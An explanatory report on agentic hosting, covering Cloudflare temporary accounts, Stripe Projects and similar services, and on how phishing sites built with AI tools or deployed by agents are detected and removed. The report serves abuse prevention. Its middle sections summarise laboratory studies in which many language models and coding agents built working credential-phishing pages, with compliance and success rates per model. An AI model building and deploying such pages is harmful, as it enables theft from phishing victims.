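# Detecting and removing malicious applications deployed at scale by AI agents

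## How an AI agent puts an application online, and who can take it down

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by running commands, reading the results and trying again. Programmers first used agents to write and test code. During 2026 several hosting companies changed their services so that an agent can also buy a domain name and put a working application on the public internet, with little or no human help. This is called agentic hosting, which an agent can sign up for, pay for and deploy to through commands or an API (an interface for programs), without a person using a dashboard.

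A malicious application is a site or service put online to deceive, steal or attack. It may be a phishing page, which imitates a trusted party such as a bank to obtain passwords, payment details or access, or it may spread malware, software that runs on a victim's device without consent. Hosting companies, domain name sellers and browser makers have long had ways to find and remove such sites. They designed these methods for human customers, and it is unclear how well they work when the customer is an AI agent.

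An AI agent can put an application online without an existing hosting account, and without anyone opening a browser or typing in an email address. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque) demonstrates this with a deployment from June 2026, when Cloudflare, which hosts applications and carries traffic for millions of websites, had just introduced temporary accounts. A developer tells a coding agent to write a "hello world" application, deploy it and ask no questions. The agent has no Cloudflare account, password or key. It writes the script and runs `wrangler deploy` (Wrangler is Cloudflare's command-line tool). The command can't finish without credentials, so Wrangler prints a hint to run it again with `--temporary`. When the agent does, Cloudflare creates an account, the script goes live at a public address ending in workers.dev, and the agent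 fetches the page to check that it matches the code.

### The parties and what each can switch off

Several companies may be involved in keeping one web address online, and they have very different powers over it. The host is the company whose machines store and run the application. In the example, Cloudflare is the host and also supplies the address, a platform subdomain. This is a free address under the host's own domain, such as name.workers.dev or name.vercel.app. If the application has its own domain instead, a registrar and a registry are also involved. The registrar sells domain names and can suspend them. The registry runs an ending such as .com or .dev, keeps the authoritative database of names under it, and publishes the records computers use to find them. Many sites also use a content delivery network (CDN), a layer of servers that passes pages from the host to visitors and filters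 out attacks on the way. Public records for these sites show the CDN's network address, so the CDN appears to outsiders to be the host.

Anyone who finds a harmful site can notify its host or registrar by sending an abuse report. If the company agrees and acts, the site becomes unreachable at its source, which is called a takedown. A blocklist is a list of harmful addresses that browsers, mail filters or networks use to warn users or block access, but the site stays up for anyone whose software doesn't use the list. Uptime is how long a malicious site stays reachable, and an uptime figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it starts when the site goes up or when it is first reported. For a site that went up on Monday and was first reported on Thursday, the two figures differ by three days.

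Agentic hosting adds an orchestrator, a platform the user has already signed in to. The orchestrator vouches for the user and arranges payment when the agent opens accounts elsewhere.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | The code and files, the account, and the account's other projects | One application, or the whole account |
| CDN | The traffic, and the host's real network address | Its own service to the site; the content stays at the host |
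| Registrar | The customer's account, the age of the domain, the servers it points to | The whole domain |
| Registry | Every domain under its ending, and which registrar sold it | The whole domain |
| Blocklist operator | The page as its scanners or its reporters saw it | Nothing at the source; it can only warn or block users of the list |
| Orchestrator | The user's sign-in, payment method and purchases made through it | Further accounts and payments through it |

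One company can appear in several rows. Cloudflare is a CDN, a host and a registrar, and according to its *Our approach to abuse*, its response to a report depends on which of these services it provides to the site. Most reports it receives concern sites for which it is only the CDN. It forwards these to the site's operator and the real host, and gives the host the network address it needs to find the content. When Cloudflare stores the content itself, it can remove the content or disable access to it. It then generally notifies the operator, who may persuade it to restore the page. Cloudflare stores applications on temporary accounts itself, so it can act on them directly.

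ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* explains that registrars and registries can act only on a domain as it was registered, and that suspending it also takes down every subdomain. (ICANN contracts with registries and registrars for endings such as .com.) Suspending workers.dev to stop one phishing page would therefore cut off every other application at a workers.dev address. In practice, only the host can remove a single application on a platform subdomain, so the registrar's power to suspend domains, on which much of the older practice relies, is not a usable option there.

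### Stripe Projects

Cloudflare opened two routes in 2026, the first on 30 April. It designed that one with the payments company Stripe, as part of a product called Stripe Projects. Cloudflare (2026) divides the exchange into discovery, authorization and payment.

The user first installs Stripe's command-line tool and signs in to Stripe, then asks the agent for something such as an application on a new domain. The agent runs a catalogue command that returns a machine-readable list of services and chooses from it, so the user doesn't need to know the providers beforehand. When the agent requests a service, Stripe attests the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, the user sees a consent screen and grants access. Otherwise, Cloudflare creates an account automatically and returns credentials, which Stripe's tool stores and the agent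 can use. For a paid service, Stripe also sends a payment token that Cloudflare can charge without the agent seeing the card number. By default, Stripe limits the agent to 100 dollars a month with any one provider.

A person still has to sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and add a payment method if the Stripe account lacks one. The agent can then obtain a new account, buy a domain, put the application online and get an API token, the secret string that authorises later commands.

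The product has grown since April, and Stripe now lists more than 60 providers, including the hosts Vercel, Netlify, Railway, Render and Fly.io, the domain sellers Spaceship and Squarespace, and several email and telephone messaging services. Stripe enforces the spending limit separately for each provider, so a user with a 100-dollar limit can run up 300 dollars a month across three providers, or 6,000 across 60. Scripts and agents can use one option to accept a provider's terms without a prompt and another to answer confirmation prompts automatically. But if the tool opens a browser for sign-in, Stripe instructs the agent to stop and wait for the user.

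Any platform with signed-in users can be the orchestrator, not just Stripe. A maker of coding agents, for example, could open a Cloudflare account for each of its customers with one API call. The host then knows its customers only as well as the orchestrator does. Cloudflare matches users by email address, according to its announcement, which sets no minimum for what an orchestrator must have checked.

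Stripe asks for more in a newer interface for such platforms, which was still in private preview in November 2026. According to Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, the account owner may have to give a legal name and date of birth and confirm an emailed passcode, depending on the country and account type. Stripe warns platforms that a contact email alone does not establish who the owner is. It also tells them to get fresh approval from an authorised user before they create a project, connect a provider or raise a usage limit.

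### Temporary accounts

The June route dispenses with identity and payment altogether. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* gives the procedure in enough detail to follow each step.

Wrangler first asks Cloudflare for a challenge and receives a random seed and two numbers, *k* and *g*. The challenge is a proof of work, a computation whose only purpose is to cost the requester some effort. Wrangler applies SHA-256, a function that turns any input into an unpredictable string of 32 bytes, to the seed. It then applies the function to the result, and to the result of that, *k* × *g* times in all, and saves a checkpoint after every *g* steps:

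c₀ = SHA-256(seed), and cᵢ = SHA-256 applied *g* times to cᵢ₋₁, for i = 1 to *k*.

The answer is the full list of checkpoints. In Cloudflare's sample challenge, *k* is 8,000 and *g* is 2,000, for a total of 16 million hashes. Each hash needs the one before it, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. A checker who has the checkpoints can recompute any one stretch without the rest. The sample takes one processor core some seconds, or tens of seconds in slow software.

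To create the account, Wrangler sends Cloudflare only the solution and an acceptance of its terms of service and privacy policy, with no name, email address, telephone number or card details. On the command line, Wrangler prints a notice that continuing means accepting the terms and policy, and it treats continuing as acceptance. Cloudflare returns an account name, an API token and a claim link, and the application appears at an address made up of the script's name, the account's name and workers.dev.

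A temporary Cloudflare account can do less than a permanent one. It can serve up to 1,000 static files of at most 5 MiB each, and it can use one database of up to 100 MB, key-value storage and message queues. That is enough to host a page with a form and store what visitors type into it. Cloudflare also limits how fast anyone can create these accounts and may refuse requests that fail further abuse checks, which it does not describe.

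For 60 minutes, the agent can change and redeploy the application any number of times. To keep the application, a person must open the claim link, sign in to Cloudflare or create an account there, and complete the transfer within that time. If nobody does, Cloudflare deletes the agent's account and everything in it. The agent can then run the same command again to get a new account. The application comes back at a new address, because the address includes the account's name.

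Cloudflare also lets other platforms create temporary accounts through an API, so that an AI site builder can show a user a live preview. The platform must get the user's agreement to the terms, and its server solves the challenge and keeps the token. In July, Cloudflare (2026) added Cloudflare Drop, which gives manually uploaded folders of static files the same one-hour lifetime.

### What other platforms offer

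Netlify (2026), a host for websites and web applications, offered deployment without sign-up before Cloudflare did. On 31 March it announced an `--allow-anonymous` option and recommended it for agents that need temporary projects. The project goes live at once, and Netlify removes it after an hour if nobody has claimed it. Vercel, another host for web applications, has an equivalent command that puts the application at an address on tmp.now. Vercel says the application can be claimed for an hour.

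Vercel and Cloudflare handle temporary deployments differently in ways that matter for abuse. Vercel refuses them in continuous-integration systems, the automated pipelines that build and publish software, and requires a login instead. Vercel also requires an account to redeploy an expired temporary project, whereas Cloudflare issues another temporary account. At both companies, anyone who has the claim link can take ownership.

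Vercel also lets platforms build applications for users and then transfer ownership to them. The platform's agent uploads and deploys the files, then creates a transfer request that stays valid for 24 hours, according to Vercel's *Claim Deployments*. Until the user accepts the transfer, the platform is Vercel's customer, and an abuse report about the application would lead to it.

*Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026), from the login software company WorkOS, proposes that any service publish a plain text file with instructions for agents that want to register. The service decides which of three methods to allow. It can accept a signed statement from a trusted agent provider that the agent acts for a particular user, which resembles the Stripe route. It can require a six-digit code that the user passes to the agent. Or it can issue a credential immediately, with whatever limited permissions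 it chooses, and let the user confirm with the code later, much as Cloudflare's temporary accounts do. WorkOS collaborated with Cloudflare on the launch, so sign-up by agents may well spread beyond the few hosts that have built their own version.

### Three ways a harmful application gets online

If a criminal directs the agent, the account exists for the fraud, so the host can delete both the application and the account without destroying anything of value. ICANN's advisory gives a similar example for registrars. A new customer's five-day-old domain contains only a copy of a large bank's login screen, which is being distributed by email or text message. The registrar suspends the whole domain within two business days, a timeframe ICANN gives as an illustration rather than a deadline.

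An honest user's agent can also publish something harmful by mistake. Suppose a developer wants to test a password manager and asks an agent for a realistic copy of a bank's login page. The agent builds it and, following its instructions to deploy without asking questions, puts it at a public address. A scanner would identify it as a phishing page, and a stranger who found it might type in a real password. The developer may not know that the page is public. Messaging the developer would resolve the problem, while suspending the developer's account could take down unrelated work. But if the agent used a temporary account that nobody has claimed, the host has no way to contact the developer and can only remove the page or wait for the account's hour to run out.

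The remaining case is a legitimate application that someone later breaks into. It is not malicious as defined above, though it may harm visitors in the same way. The DNS Abuse Institute's *Compromised Sites and Malicious Registrations* gives the usual example, a site on a content management system such as WordPress whose owner has not updated it or has installed an insecure plugin. The institute argues that such sites need a different response from malicious registrations. ICANN's example is a car dealership's three-year-old domain, full of ordinary content, with phishing on one franchisee's subdomain. The registrar leaves the domain up, because suspending it would also stop the company's email, and asks the owner to remove the page by a set date.

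Agentic hosting also gives intruders some new ways to attack. A stolen API token lets its holder publish under the owner's account, and Stripe's tool stores credentials in plain text in a file on the developer's machine. Someone who finds a claim link in a log can take over the linked application.

Telling the cases apart is harder with temporary accounts than with ordinary domains. In both of ICANN's examples, the registrar relies on the domain's age and what else it is used for, and researchers on the COMAR project identified 38 attributes of a domain or website that help make the same distinction. Much of that evidence is missing for a temporary account, because every such account is less than an hour old, legitimate or not, and most will hold a single application with no history. The host can still examine the application's code, which a registrar doesn't have, and the pattern of requests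 that created the account.

### When the customer is software

Agents already account for a large share of activity at the companies that report it. Vercel said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its deployments, up from under three percent six months before. At Stripe, agents make 70 percent of command-line requests for API resources, according to Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. The mass-market host Hostinger is at an earlier stage. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Hostinger says developers now use AI for deployment* that by August, 19,000 of its customers had used a tool for managing their hosting from AI coding assistants. About 1,500 used it daily, and together they made 30,000 to 40,000 changes and other actions a day. All of these figures come from the companies' own announcements promoting the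 products. They combine honest and dishonest use and include agents working in accounts that people opened in the ordinary way, so they show how much agents deploy but give little indication of how often agents sign up alone.

AI agents make deployment faster and more frequent. Signing up with a host once involved a form, a confirmation email and a tour of the dashboard, but now takes one command, and the agent can check its own work and publish a corrected version straight away. Chatterjee and colleagues describe trial and error as the agent's great strength and say that agents need cheap, throwaway places to deploy. An honest developer's agent may therefore create several short-lived applications in an afternoon, so a host that treats many quick deployments as a warning sign will flag a good deal of legitimate work.

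There may also be no person involved at sign-up. A conventional form gives the host an email address, often a payment card, and some evidence that a person filled it in. With Stripe Projects, the host relies on the orchestrator to vouch for the email address and card, and with an unclaimed temporary account it has neither. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* reprinted a comment by Ronald Simons, the founder of Treenia, who wrote that temporary credentials solve the deployment problem but leave open how anyone will establish lasting ownership and accountability for what agents build.

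Hosts also have a commercial reason not to bring a person back into the deployment process. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that an agent stuck at a login step "may choose to deploy elsewhere". Netlify and Vercel offer the same one-hour deployments, so the agent can switch hosts with one command.

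## Evidence of malicious sites built with AI and hosted on developer platforms

Security companies have found many phishing pages that criminals built with AI tools, and many more on the free hosting that developers use. A page's address may not show which group it belongs to. Vercel, for example, offers both an AI site builder and ordinary hosting, so a page at a vercel.app address may have been built with the AI tool or uploaded from a phishing kit, a ready-made package of files for running a phishing site. Evidence that AI agents put malicious sites online by themselves is much more limited, consisting of a headline, a forecast, and laboratory tests in which agents did part of the work.

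Most of the figures come from companies that sell phishing protection. They see a lot of phishing, but each sees mainly what reaches its own customers and data feeds, and reports of a growing threat help its sales.

### Pages built with AI tools

Lovable, a service that turns a written description into a working website, is the best-documented case. It also hosts what it builds, at addresses ending in lovable.app, so the address alone is good evidence that someone made the page with AI. According to Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, published in 2025, the email security company had detected tens of thousands of Lovable addresses as threats every month since February. The number of sites is probably smaller. Phishers may advertise one site under thousands of customised addresses, as APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) explains.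 (APWG, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, is an industry association that collects reports of phishing.)

In several campaigns that Proofpoint describes, the Lovable page only directed visitors to another site. One campaign in February 2025 sent hundreds of thousands of messages to more than 5,000 organisations. The links led to an AI-built lovable.app page with a simple maths puzzle, and anyone who solved it went on to a counterfeit Microsoft sign-in page. That page ran on Tycoon, an existing phishing service that criminals rent. Tycoon relays the victim's password and one-time code to the real sign-in page and captures the resulting session. A campaign imitating the cryptocurrency lender Aave also used a Lovable page to send visitors to a second fake site.

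A June 2025 campaign impersonating the delivery company UPS sent only about 3,500 messages, but the whole theft took place inside a Lovable application, which collected personal details, card numbers and text-message codes and posted them to a channel on the messaging service Telegram. The site came from a public Lovable project called "ups-flow-harvester". Lovable let anyone copy projects made with free accounts, so another criminal could have copied this one and changed the brand and Telegram details by typing a request. Proofpoint reported the project and Lovable removed it. Lovable also took down a separate phishing cluster with hundreds of domains within a week, and said it had added automated checks that July.

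There is also direct evidence that criminals have misused v0, Vercel's AI site builder. De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, reported that they had used it to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including a customer of the login company Okta. Okta's researchers reproduced the result. The criminals also kept the copied logos on Vercel's servers, which makes a page look more legitimate and avoids links to hosts that scanners already distrust. Vercel restricted access to the sites. The post recommends Okta's own sign-in product as a defence, and it gives no count, so it doesn't show how common the abuse was.

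Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut*, by Luke Wood, says that abuse reports about one AI site builder rose from fewer than 250 a month in January 2025 to more than 4,000 a month by October. On another platform, attacks using AI tools rose from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Netcraft names neither platform and doesn't say how many sites they host, so readers can't tell whether abuse grew faster than ordinary use. Netcraft also has a large commercial stake in the subject, because customers pay it to find phishing sites and have them removed. *Netcraft wins five more top US banks as takedowns rise* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that by early September the company had carried out 4.1 million takedowns in 2026, more than in all of 2025, and worked for seven of the twelve largest US financial institutions.

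In a long-running campaign against cryptocurrency holders, Netcraft staff found pages that still contained text from the AI tool, sometimes including a warning about phishing that the model had written as a safety measure. The criminals presumably published these pages without reading them. But most pages carry no such text, and Wood says that determining whether AI generated a website "is not an exact science". A builder's free subdomain shows where a page was made, but once the criminal moves the page to a separate domain, it can look like any other website.

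### Pages hosted on developer platforms

Most platform subdomains show where a page is hosted but not whether it was built with AI. In 2025, the security software company Trend Micro counted fake captcha pages, which phishers put in front of the real phishing page so that automated scanners see only a harmless puzzle. It found 52 such sites on vercel.app, 43 on lovable.app and three on netlify.app. It suggested that Vercel had more than Lovable for a reason unrelated to AI, which is that Vercel is older and criminals may know it better. The 43 Lovable sites can't be compared directly with Proofpoint's tens of thousands a month, because Proofpoint counted web addresses of every malicious kind found in email, while Trend Micro counted sites of a single kind.

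DeHarty (2026), in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder*, goes further and treats phishing on Vercel as largely a product of v0. DeHarty works for Cofense, which sells phishing defence. In one campaign, criminals pose as recruiters for brands such as Nike, Adidas and Ferrari, invite the victim to book an interview, and then show a fake Facebook or Google login. DeHarty says that Vercel's AI product created both the calendar page and the login page, but does not explain how Cofense established this. The article does show that v0 can make such pages, because a Cofense analyst used it to copy Microsoft's sign-in page without paying or opening an account. Cofense also charts phishers' use of Vercel from 2022 onwards, but Vercel introduced v0 only in 2023, so the chart cannot be a count of pages made with v0.

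Interisle, a consulting firm that has measured phishing for six years, does not attribute most of what it finds to AI. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) reports that phishing on free web hosting accounts fell between Interisle's 2024 and 2025 studies, largely because there was less of it on Google's Blogspot. It then grew in the 2026 study as phishers made much heavier use of other providers' subdomains. The report says phishers like these accounts because companies trust addresses under well-known domains such as pages.dev, the sites come with valid security certificates, and developer platforms struggle to spot disguised scripts quickly. It also lists AI tools such as v0 as a reason, but the other reasons don't depend on them.

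The best recent count of where this phishing is hosted, covering 15 July to 20 October 2026, is in Mohamed Hamed's CircleID article *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*. Hamed founded the anti-phishing firm PhishEye, which gathered 29,300 phishing indicators (web addresses, domains and network addresses) from public feeds and its own searches. Of these, 9,169 (31.3 percent) were on free hosting, site builders, developer platforms or public storage. Google's services accounted for 3,560, Cloudflare's for 2,354 and Vercel's for 1,046. Google's total includes Blogger and Google Sites, which long predate AI site builders. Vercel, the platform security companies most often connect with AI-built phishing, accounted for less than 4 percent of all the indicators.

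Free hosting seems to be less common in attacks on US banks. *Nearly 40,000 phishing attacks hit US financial firms in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Netcraft's finding that one in eight phishing addresses in the first half of the year, or about 5,000, used free hosting. The two samples differ in targets, dates and probably in what they count as free hosting, so the gap between 12.5 and 31.3 percent is not evidence of a trend.

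This evidence doesn't show what share of all phishing involves AI. APWG recorded 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026, and Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* puts the total for May to July at 1,450,117. APWG sorts attacks by the industry they target and the companies that host them, but has no category for sites built with AI or deployed by agents. Netcraft's second platform had 1,500 attacks in March 2026. APWG's first-quarter total of 971,181 averages about 324,000 a month, so that platform would account for roughly half a percent of that month's attacks. Many other platforms and AI-built pages on separate domains would add to the number, but the available data isn't enough to calculate a total.

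### What language models can build in tests

Laboratory tests, unlike counts of addresses, can show whether AI-built phishing pages work. *PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models by asking them to imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, including the server code that receives what a visitor types. Four of the models were commercial, six were open, and four were "uncensored", meaning versions of open models with the original safety restrictions removed. The models answered 96.8 percent of 30,192 requests, and 28,121 of the answers displayed as usable pages.

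A program then opened each page, typed in invented login details, submitted the form and checked whether the server had saved them to a file. The whole process worked for 10,889 pages, or 38.7 percent. For comparison, the researchers took 4,409 real phishing kits, collected through APWG between July 2021 and March 2025, and selected the 64 that imitate the same four brands. Of those 64 kits, 37 worked, or 57.8 percent.

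| Source of the pages | Tested | Worked | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 4.1 | 1,975 | 1,771 | 89.7% |
| Llama 4 | 2,037 | 1,611 | 79.1% |
| Real kits, without the 13 that researchers could not check | 51 | 37 | 72.5% |
| Gemini | 2,051 | 1,455 | 70.9% |
| All 64 real kits | 64 | 37 | 57.8% |
| All 14 models | 28,121 | 10,889 | 38.7% |
| GPT 5 | 1,682 | 565 | 33.6% |

The kits and the generated pages were tested differently, so their success rates are only loosely comparable. Ji and colleagues judged a kit by checking the address to which it sends stolen passwords, whereas a generated page had to save the test details to a file. In 13 kits that address was still a placeholder, so the researchers could not tell whether the kit worked. Some of the 13 would presumably work once a criminal filled in the address. Leaving them out raises the kits' success rate to 72.5 percent, which puts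 Gemini just below the kits instead of above them. GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 do better than the kits either way.

The average of 38.7 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a competent criminal could achieve, because a criminal needs only one good model. The uncensored models, which refuse least, did poorly. Their success rate on any one brand rarely passed 45 percent, even when the request was explicitly for a phishing page. In the most common failure (7,061 cases), the form seemed to work and the server reported success, but the code never saved the password. GPT 5 often produced code that sent visitors on to the genuine site without saving their details. The researchers cautiously suggest that this may be a way of withholding the harmful part of the code.

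Cost is no obstacle, since Gemini averaged 22 seconds and 0.2 cents per page, or about two dollars for a thousand attempts. GPT 5 averaged 93 seconds and 71 cents per page.

The generated pages worked better than they looked. Ji and colleagues showed 61 people the generated pages beside the originals and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (nearly identical). The average was 2.02, and GPT 4.1 scored highest at 3.05. The crowded Wells Fargo page was the hardest to copy. Software checks found the brand's name on 84.4 percent of generated pages but its logo on only 18.2 percent. The logo appeared on 42.2 percent of pages from the kits, which usually include the real image file. Victims don't see the original beside the copy, so a page with a low rating could still deceive them. A criminal could also add the right logo, which the study's rules did not allow.

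The study also leaves out much of what a coding agent does. The models wrote code without running it, so none could find and fix the error that left the password file empty. An agent can run a page, submit a test login and try again, which ought to raise the success rate, although Ji and colleagues did not test this.

In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026), of the University of Luxembourg, tested 40 models as coding agents. Spear-phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation. They gave each model five versions of a request, each with a picture of the website to copy, inside a programming editor that let the agent create files and run programs without a person approving each step. In February 2026 they published the resulting 200 sets of website code.

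GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that produced a website that ran for all five requests, while Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama models never did. Many of the failed sites needed only small repairs, which the researchers didn't make because they wanted to imitate a user who can't program. Models that used more tools, such as commands to create files or run code, tended to do better, partly because the weaker models described how to build the site instead of building it.

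The researchers measured how closely each site resembled the original by comparing screenshots pixel by pixel, then rescaled the scores so that the best site got 100 percent and the worst zero. GPT-5-Codex scored 100, GPT-5 96 and GPT-5.2-Codex 92, while no model from outside OpenAI scored above 31. These scores are relative, so 92 percent doesn't mean that the page was 92 percent identical to the original. Pixel comparison also lowers the score of a page whose layout has shifted slightly, even if a person would hardly notice.

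The test for success was also much easier to pass than in the study by Ji and colleagues. The site only had to start without errors and show a page on the researchers' own computer, and nobody checked whether it could capture a password. Malloy and Tegawende also contradict themselves about refusals. In describing their method, they write that every model complied, but in their results they report that Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 refused. The token counts support the results, since Opus 4.5 used only about 520 tokens (short pieces of text), far too few to build a website.

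Neither study put a page on the public internet. Ji and colleagues excluded hosting, domain registration and ways of avoiding takedown, and Malloy and Tegawende ran everything locally. Cloudflare's temporary accounts let an agent publish a page, so an agent can do each part of the job. But these experiments don't show how often one would complete every part, or how it would respond when a host removed its page.

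### Agents acting on their own

Whether agents already run phishing sites depends on how much an agent must do to count as running one. It might only deploy the site to an account that a criminal opened and pays for. It might also open the account itself, through Stripe Projects or as a temporary account, and put up a new copy when the old one disappears.

Criminals probably already use agents in their own accounts, though this is only an inference. Agents trigger most of Vercel's deployments, and there is no obvious reason phishers would be slower than other customers to adopt a tool that saves work.

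The evidence that agents open accounts themselves is very weak. The closest is the headline of Udinmwen's article, which says that "threat actors turn to agentic AI and free developer hosting". The phrase could refer to agents that write pages, choose victims or send messages, and the finding that one in eight addresses used free hosting doesn't measure the use of agents. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* reports only a forecast by the security vendor Zscaler, which expects phishing to become more automated in 2026, with AI agents targeting other AI agents.

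Two detailed cases from late 2026 point to more familiar methods. In *One Phishing Kit, 29 Fake Banks*, Talampas (2026), of the security company Netskope, traced 29 fake online banks to one reusable kit. Most of the banks' throwaway domains had little or no reputation record when they first appeared. In *Phishing operator targeting US banks exposed by malware on his own computers*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on 818 phishing domains aimed at more than 170 US banks and credit unions. The threat intelligence firm KELA linked one of the campaign's servers to a human operator. A kit can be copied to hundreds of domains without any AI, so a large number of sites is not enough to show that an AI agent was involved.

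Automation is increasing, but people still rent it and direct it. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found a 1,380 percent rise in device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025. In this kind of attack, the criminal persuades someone to enter a code on a genuine sign-in page, which gives the criminal's device access to the account. Axios adds that criminals are automating whole attack workflows even though they generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) credits much of the growth to one criminal service, which charges between 600 and 1,500 dollars for a subscription and uses AI to write a different message for each victim. Its customers are people who want to run phishing campaigns,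 and SC Media does not describe an agent opening hosting accounts.

Hamed's figures give a rough upper limit on the share of detected phishing that came from Cloudflare's temporary accounts. The PhishEye count began a few weeks after Cloudflare introduced these accounts, and it includes their workers.dev addresses under Cloudflare. All of Cloudflare's services, including its other hosting, storage and tunnelling products, made up 8 percent of the indicators. Phishing from temporary accounts must therefore have been a smaller share of what the feeds caught, and possibly a very small one. The feeds may miss many of these pages, though, because an unclaimed page lasts only an hour and can disappear before anyone reports it.

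Outside observers can't do much better than this, because a page that an agent published looks the same as one that a person published with the same tool, and a feed doesn't record who opened the account or how. The hosts do have that information. Cloudflare can tell which of the pages it removed were on temporary accounts, and Stripe and its partner hosts can tell which accounts came through Stripe Projects. Those records would not identify agents working in accounts that people opened, unless the host also logs which program sent the deployment command.

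## Controls at account creation: price, identity, payment and rate limits

A host's first chance to stop a malicious application comes when a person or their agent requests an account. A phisher and an honest developer look much alike then, since neither has published anything, but the host can still make each account cost something. This cost affects criminals more than honest customers, because a developer may keep one account for years while a phisher needs a new one whenever a host removes a page.

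Charging for an account is the simplest control. If the host asks for a payment card, even for a free service, the criminal has to find a card that works, and the host can link accounts that share it. Identity checks range from an emailed code, which is very easy to pass, to an official document, which the criminal must steal, forge or borrow. Proof of work requires the customer to use computing time. A rate limit caps how many accounts one source can open in an hour, however much the customer would pay. A host can also restrict what new accounts can do, so that accounts stay easy to open but a throwaway one is of little use.

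### Evidence from domain registrars

The most detailed measurements of these controls come from domain registrars, not application hosts. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński et al., 2025), a project coordinated by ICANN, began with 534,000 phishing addresses on 108,000 registered domains, which three feeds listed between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude legitimate sites that had been hacked, it kept only domains registered less than 90 days before the listing and suspended by the registrar or registry within a month after it. About 28,000 domains at 157 registrars met both conditions.

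The researchers also compiled 73 features of registrars and domain endings, such as prices, payment methods, free extras and checks on customers. They collected some of these by hand, for example by trying to open accounts with an email address without an @ sign. They had this information for only 31 of the registrars, so the analysis covers 14,474 of the 28,000 domains.

They then merged the 73 features into 14 and fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. Each of its 1,066 observations is one registrar paired with one domain ending. NameSilo's .top domains, for instance, make up the pair with the most abuse, at 1,807 malicious domains. The model has the form

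log(expected number of malicious domains) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

so one more unit of a feature multiplies the expected number by e to the power of its coefficient. The coefficient for a dollar of discount is 0.398, and e^0.398 is 1.49, or 49 percent more malicious domains.

| Feature | Coefficient | Malicious domains | Also separates malicious from honest domains? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount, per dollar | 0.398 | 49% more | Yes |
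| Registration price, per dollar | −0.068 | 6.6% more for each dollar less | No |
| API for registration or account creation | 1.608 | 401% more | No |
| Free DNS service | 1.113 | 205% more | No |
| Free web hosting | 0.632 | 88% more | No |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | 0.261 | 30% more | No |
| Restrictions on who may register | −1.005 | 63% fewer | Yes |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −1.214 | 70% fewer | No |
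| Accepts bank transfer | −1.345 | 74% fewer | No |
| Free security certificate | −1.669 | 81% fewer | No |

The 49 percent figure compares offers that have the same registration price but differ by a dollar in discount. The price itself has a much weaker association, 6.6 percent per dollar. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (Interisle, 2026) cites the 49 percent as the result of cutting the price by a dollar, a misreading that the wording of the original study's abstract makes easy.

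The last column comes from a second model, in which Nosyk and colleagues compared the malicious domains with about 15,400 honest ones. Only two features reliably separated the groups. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by about 1.3 percent, and restrictions lowered them by about 19 percent. An API, free hosting, and email or phone checks made no clear difference. Honest customers probably like APIs and free hosting too, so a registrar that offers them may sell more domains of every kind. The first model cannot rule this out because it has no variable for a registrar's size.

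There are other reasons not to treat the percentages as effects. Most of the features belong to a registrar as a whole, so the 1,066 observations effectively compare a few dozen companies. NameSilo sold 40 percent of the malicious domains, so anything unusual about it could be mistaken for the effect of a feature it offers. Free web hosting was available for only 254 of the 14,474 registrations, and its estimate of 88 percent has a plausible range of 32 to 169 percent. Free certificates are associated with much less abuse even though phishers want certificates, which suggests that the model is picking up other differences between registrars. The sample also contains only domains that someone suspended within a month, so a registrar that ignores abuse would appear to have less of it than it does.

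The evidence is weaker still for application hosts, because the researchers removed free platform subdomains from the sample. A temporary Cloudflare account combines an API, free hosting and a price of zero with no email or phone check. These conditions are associated with more abuse at registrars, but multiplying their percentages together would be meaningless because no seller in the data offered anything similar. The 401 percent figure for APIs also combines two functions. Twelve registrars let programs register domains and only four let them create accounts, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of automatic account creation alone.

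### The .cn price rise

Changes to the rules and price for .cn, China's country domain, provide something closer to an experiment. In 2007 its registry, CNNIC, began selling domains for one yuan, about 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk. On 14 December 2009 new rules took effect that required paper documents from applicants and restricted registration by individuals, and the lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about ten dollars. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the domains in spam messages before and after the change in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011).

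Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately. By mid-January they were registering domains under .ru, Russia's ending, at about their earlier rate for .cn. They kept advertising .cn sites for another six weeks, apparently from a stockpile, then switched within a week. The total volume of spam did not change. Krebs on Security (2010) reported the same move in separate data from the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Because the price and the identity rules changed together, neither study can show which change drove the spammers out.

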